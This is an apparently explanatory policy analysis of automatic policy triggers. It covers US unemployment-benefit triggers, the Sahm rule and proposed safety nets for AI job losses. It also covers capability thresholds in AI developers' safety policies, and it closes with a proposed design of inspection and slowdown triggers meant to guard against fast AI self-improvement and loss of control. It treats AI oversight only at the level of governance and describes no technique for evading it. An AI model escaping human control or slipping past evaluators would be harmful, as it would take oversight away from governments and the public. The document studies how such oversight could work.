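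Lowering a trigger's threshold makes it go off earlier but causes more false alarms. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.2% and then starts to rise by 0.2 percentage points a month, and a trigger compares the average of the latest three months with the old rate. The trigger goes off in the third month if the threshold is a rise of 0.3 points, in the fourth if it is 0.5 points, and in the sixth if it is a full point. The 0.3-point threshold gains only one month over the 0.5-point threshold, and ordinary noise would set it off much more often.

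How many false alarms to accept depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm goes off, C the cost of acting needlessly, and B the net benefit of acting when it is necessary. Acting is worthwhile if

**p > C ÷ (B + C)**

If a necessary response would do four times as much good as a needless one would do harm, a government should act when the danger is at least 20% likely. If it would do 99 times as much good, 1% is enough. This favors early triggers for irreversible harms, but only if the action would prevent them. If one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the benefit of pausing might be close to zero.

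### Extended Benefits in 2008 and 2020

The United States has had an economic trigger of this kind since 1970. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits program adds weeks in states where unemployment is high. States must use the first test below and can choose to add the second.

| Test | Measure | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
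| Required | Share of insured workers drawing regular benefits, over 13 weeks | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the two previous years | 13 |
| Optional | Unemployment rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either previous year | 13 |
| Optional, higher level | The same | 8% | The same | 20 |

The program works quickly once a state crosses the level. Data published on November 21, 2008 showed that Oregon's unemployment rate had reached 6.5%, and the state's extra benefits began 16 days later (U.S. Department of Labor, 2008). The rate then rose to 8.1%, which moved Oregon to the higher level on February 15, 2009 (U.S. Department of Labor, *Notice of a Change in Status of an Extended Benefit (EB) Period*, 2009). But the national recession had started in December 2007, so the first extra benefits came about a year into it.

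Congress had not waited for the automatic program, Extended Benefits. Its separate emergency program ran from July 6, 2008, to December 28, 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession*. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, noted that most workers in high-unemployment states could draw 59 weeks of state and emergency benefits before they needed Extended Benefits (NELP 2009). Those who used all 59 weeks had therefore first claimed benefits more than a year before they reached Extended Benefits.

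The comparison with earlier years is meant to stop a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extra benefits forever, but it also ends them when unemployment stays high for long enough. In December 2010, Congress let states look back three years instead of two, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) shows the effect in two states. In October 2011, Alabama had 9.9% unemployment and was still paying extra benefits, because its rate was about twice that of three years before. Arizona's rate of 9.3% was also far above its rate three years before, but its extra benefits had ended in June because it still looked back only two years.

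In 2020 the program started much faster because the number of people drawing benefits rose sharply. It eventually switched on in every state except South Dakota, according to the People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021), but then it switched off too soon. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* reports that Minnesota's extra benefits began in May 2020 and ended while long-term unemployment was still high. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-49* (2020) shows that Arizona's ended on December 12, when unemployment was 7.4% but only 4.16% of insured workers were drawing regular benefits. The required test counts only people on regular benefits. Someone who uses up 26 weeks without finding work drops out of the count, so the measure can fall just as more people need the extension.

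A fixed cutoff would avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to choose it, and the choice affects how many states qualify. The Economic Policy Institute counted the states that would have kept longer unemployment benefits after Congress's emergency program ended. With a cutoff of 6% unemployment, 27 states would have kept them in 2014 and seven in 2016. With a cutoff of 5%, 37 states would have kept them in 2014 and 21 in 2016.

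Congress has temporarily extended unemployment benefits nine times, according to Equitable Growth's July 2026 brief, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. The brief attributes the small role of the automatic extension program to its flawed triggers. In 2008 and 2020, the automatic rule mattered less than politicians' agreement to spend money on a crisis they could see.

### The Sahm rule

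The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in 2019. It goes off when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. Applied to past data, it goes off early in every US recession since 1970. Sahm wanted the government to send everyone money automatically when this happened, with payments totaling 0.7% of GDP in the first year.

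In 2020 the rule would not have triggered until May 8, when the April unemployment figures were published, six weeks after Congress passed its relief law. The March rate, published on April 3, raised the average by only about 0.3 points, too little to trigger it.

The Sahm rule probably gave a false alarm in 2024. On August 2, BLS reported that unemployment had risen to 4.3% in July. That brought the three-month average to 4.13%, 0.53 points above its earlier low of 3.6%. No recession followed. Sahm had warned that the rule might mislead because immigration had brought many new people into the labor market, and unemployment rises when people start looking for work as well as when they lose it. Her proposed payments to households would have cost the government about $200 billion and stimulated an economy that didn't need it while inflation was still above target.

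The rule could also miss AI-driven job losses if they came slowly. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.4 points a year for fifteen years, from 4% to 10%. It is never 0.5 points above its level twelve months earlier, so the Sahm rule never triggers. The optional Extended Benefits test would trigger at 6.5%, but it would switch off when unemployment passed 8.8%, because a rise of 0.8 points in two years would then be less than 10% of the earlier rate. Both rules are designed to detect recessions, in which unemployment rises quickly and later falls. Anthropic (2026), an economic policy framework published in June, distinguishes such a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work, which would need permanent responses. A trigger that compares this year with last year will tend to miss a lasting fall.

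### Safety nets for AI job losses

OpenAI proposed a new economic trigger in April 2026. Its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the support would end once conditions stabilized. But the summary doesn't specify what would be measured, what level would trigger the support, or who would check. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

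The hardest problem with a trigger based on "AI-driven" job losses is deciding which losses AI caused, since employers often don't know this themselves. The United States tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI for risking the same mistake with aid for "industry-specific displacement", and recommends expanding programs that cover all workers instead. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids the question of cause, but it would sometimes go off in an ordinary recession. That is hardly a drawback for income support, since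 people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too.

Anthropic's framework is more specific. It uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger because the rate is familiar and regularly measured, and it has three tiers:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and retrain workers |
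| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits through a uniform automatic trigger, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job, rules that slow the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, new taxes, perhaps a universal basic income |

Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before any disruption is visible, so that they have time to grow. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. US evidence suggests it can largely pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

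The framework's unemployment levels are far apart. After December 2007, unemployment took 22 months to rise from 5% to 10%, and by then the recession had been over for four months. The framework doesn't specify what a government should do at 7%. The top tier is also ambiguous, since the monthly record since 1948 is a little under 15%, while unemployment in 1933 was about 25%. Rules on the pace of displacement, the one measure that would directly restrain companies like Anthropic, would not apply until unemployment is around 10%. Anthropic argues that such rules must apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would only lose business to the others.

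In its July brief, Equitable Growth doubts that unemployment insurance can do this job even with better triggers. It cites a 2022 BLS report in which almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people hadn't applied for benefits. Some states pay for only 12 weeks, and Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. New graduates usually don't qualify because they haven't earned enough. Their exclusion matters here because the clearest sign of AI in the labor market so far is that employers hire fewer young people in exposed jobs. A trigger that only lengthened benefits wouldn't help most of the young people who aren't hired.

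NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) starts from the same weaknesses but argues that Congress should repair the existing system before adding to it, because the patchwork of new programs in 2020 was no substitute for reform. Anthropic also wants repairs. During the pandemic, old state computer systems were overwhelmed by claims and took months to implement emergency extensions. A four-month delay between the trigger and the checks would cancel out whatever time the trigger had saved.

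### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold is a trigger based on what an AI system can do. The three leading US developers have each written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies.

| Policy | AI research threshold | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Publish a report on the risks and its safeguards, in some cases with outside review | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
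| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighten security | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
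| Google DeepMind, September 2025, lower | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighten security and review the safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal safety councils |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, upper | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighten security further | The same |

Most of these thresholds concern the speed of AI progress, so AI research automation would trigger them long before it affected employment. But some would trigger late. In the 17-month software intelligence explosion described earlier, progress reaches five times its starting speed after about 15 months. If OpenAI then waited three months to see whether that speed lasted, its "Critical" threshold would be met in month 18, after the pace had already risen tenfold. The threshold's other criterion, a superhuman research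 scientist, could be met much sooner, but it is harder to test for.

In every case, the company that built the system decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's own staff found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs acknowledges that the leading developers largely set their own rules for these risks. He calls for mandatory national rules based on capability, common measures of progress towards self-improving AI, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose a level at which it should.

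### State laws and Amodei's proposal

US states have begun to turn company promises into legal duties, but they let the companies set the thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework with their own capability thresholds, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which is where a software intelligence explosion would begin. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

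New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that clause, which was the closest either law came to a capability trigger. Under both laws, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new one and explains the change.

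In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

The wait directly slows the feedback loop. In the earlier example with three-month generations, adding three months to each generation delayed reaching a tenfold pace by about nine months. The wait would give evaluators time to test each model before it influenced its successor, and it would allow more time for the effects of earlier models to appear in the economy.

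A law would have to define "much stronger". If it compared each model only with the previous one, a company could improve its AI in ten steps of 10% and reach a system 2.6 times as good without ever having to wait. The law would need to compare each model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period. Chan and colleagues suggest a related limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. This would close the loophole more neatly, but it requires a measure of capability that everyone trusts.

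### Why capability triggers are hard to rely on

That measure doesn't exist yet. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up are either well below or well above the company's own threshold of a doubling, depending on the method.

Tests can also miss what a model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's policy, argues that no small team of testers can find a model's abilities as well as the whole internet will after release, so companies should set their thresholds lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the same version, raised the concern that the levels were so high that a model could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "Critical" in any category. Both criticisms date from before OpenAI rewrote its thresholds in 2025, but the point about testers applies to any policy that relies on capability tests. It matters less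 for AI research, because the company measuring the model is also using it and has a strong reason to get as much out of it as it can.

Companies have also changed their rules as their models came close to triggering them. Anthropic once promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful developers set the pace. It also replaced its old research threshold, AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, with the current one. There were decent reasons for both changes, since Anthropic's rivals weren't going to stop and the old threshold was hard to test. But a trigger is weak protection if the company it binds can change it, because there will nearly always be decent reasons to change it when keeping it would cost the company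 billions of dollars.

Needless action does more harm here than with unemployment benefits, because delaying AI research also delays any good it would have done, in medicine for example. Chan and colleagues add that a badly written rule could let a government hold back every company except a favorite. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The risk is real but depends on who has to comply. A rule limited to the few developers at the frontier would mostly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals, though that wouldn't reassure a smaller company hoping to catch up with them.

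If a capability trigger goes off and no serious harm follows, it is hard to tell whether the policy response prevented the harm or there was never any danger. Support for the trigger would probably weaken each time this happened. An economic trigger has less of this problem, because anyone can see whether unemployment kept rising.

### A combined design

Income support can be tied to the unemployment rate, because a benefit that starts some months late still helps. Controls on AI research need a separate trigger based on evidence from inside AI companies, since loss of control over AI could happen while unemployment is normal. The trigger levels below are only illustrative.

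| Trigger | Goes off when | Who checks | Action | Switches off when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer benefits | Three-month unemployment is 0.5 points above its low of the past three years, or above 5.5% | BLS | 13 extra weeks in every state | Neither condition has held for three months |
| Wider support | Unemployment is above 7% | BLS | 26 extra weeks, plus payments to people who can't find a first job | It has been below 6% for three months |
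| Inspection | AI progress at any company is 1.5 times its earlier pace, or AI does 10% of research with only high-level supervision | Independent evaluators with access to internal data | Monthly reports to government and inspectors inside the company | Neither condition has held for a year |
| Slowdown | Progress is twice its earlier pace, and AI does 25% of research with only high-level supervision | A regulator, on the evaluators' advice | Outside tests and a 90-day wait before a much stronger model does research | The regulator finds that safeguards are adequate, with a new decision every year |

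The longer look-back catches a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year from 4.2%, the first trigger would go off after 15 months, but the Sahm rule never would. The fixed level of 5.5% then keeps benefits going if unemployment stays high, which would have prevented Arizona's benefit cutoff in 2011.

This trigger would have gone off in 2024 too, but the mistake would have been cheap because only people who had used up their regular benefits would have received the extra weeks. About 1.5 million Americans had been out of work for more than half a year. Paying all of them $450 a week for 13 weeks would have cost about $9 billion, compared with $200 billion for payments to everyone.

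The slowdown trigger has two conditions because either alone could easily mislead. A trigger based only on pace could have gone off in April 2024, when reasoning models sped up the rise in benchmark scores. The second condition would have prevented that false alarm because it depends on how much research AI does with only high-level supervision, which was almost none at the time.

The choice of pace matters a lot in a fast takeoff. The next table applies four levels of pace to the 17-month explosion, where pace is measured relative to the day AI takes over all AI research. The table allows 11 weeks for an outside assessment, which is how long METR spent assessing Anthropic.

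| Pace that sets off the trigger | Month in which progress reaches it | Months left until a tenfold pace | Months left after an 11-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 times | 9 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 12 to 13 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 times | 15 | 1.9 | −0.6 |

A speed-up to five times the earlier pace would be easy to distinguish from measurement error, but the assessment would end after the event. With a threshold of 1.5 times, a government would have eight months, but current methods can't reliably distinguish such a speed-up from none. The lowest threshold therefore suits inspection, which does little damage if the alarm is false and would make later measurements more accurate. With inspectors already inside the company, an assessment might take one month instead of two and a half.

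Anthropic has passed the inspection level and is close to the slowdown level, based on the figures published so far (26% of research and about twice the earlier pace). This is a problem for anyone who hoped to set the levels well before they mattered. One could raise the slowdown level to three times the earlier pace, but in the 17-month case that would shorten the warning by about three months.

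The unemployment triggers would not help against loss of control in the same case, because unemployment would start rising too late under the 24-month diffusion lag assumed earlier. The benefits they trigger could still reach people as they lost their jobs.

### Preparing before a trigger goes off

Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if governments can't yet carry out the planned response. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare emergency plans for several scenarios, ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers, and tools to check whether other companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. Some of these would take years to build.

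Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents a July 2026 statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, calling for more research on AI's economic effects and for work to begin on new policies and institutions. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI might give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Signers who disagree about how large AI's effects will be can still agree on preparation because it doesn't require them to settle that question first.

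The announcement doesn't propose any trigger, budget or deadline, and general calls like this have a poor record. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's April proposals in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026). She credited the company with putting them on paper, but said that much the same framework had been part of every major discussion of AI governance since 2022, including nine Senate forums.

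Skeptics can also question whether preparation is urgent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, governments will have time to learn what kind of help people need, and institutions designed in a hurry might solve the wrong problem. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at only 14%. At that probability, by the formula above, preparation that helps only under rapid progress must have a net benefit in that case of at least six times its cost to be worthwhile.

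Much of the preparation would be useful even without a fast takeoff. State computer systems that can pay new benefits within days would help in the next ordinary recession. Inspectors and emergency powers over AI research are harder to justify by their other uses, so the case for them depends much more on how likely one thinks a fast takeoff is.
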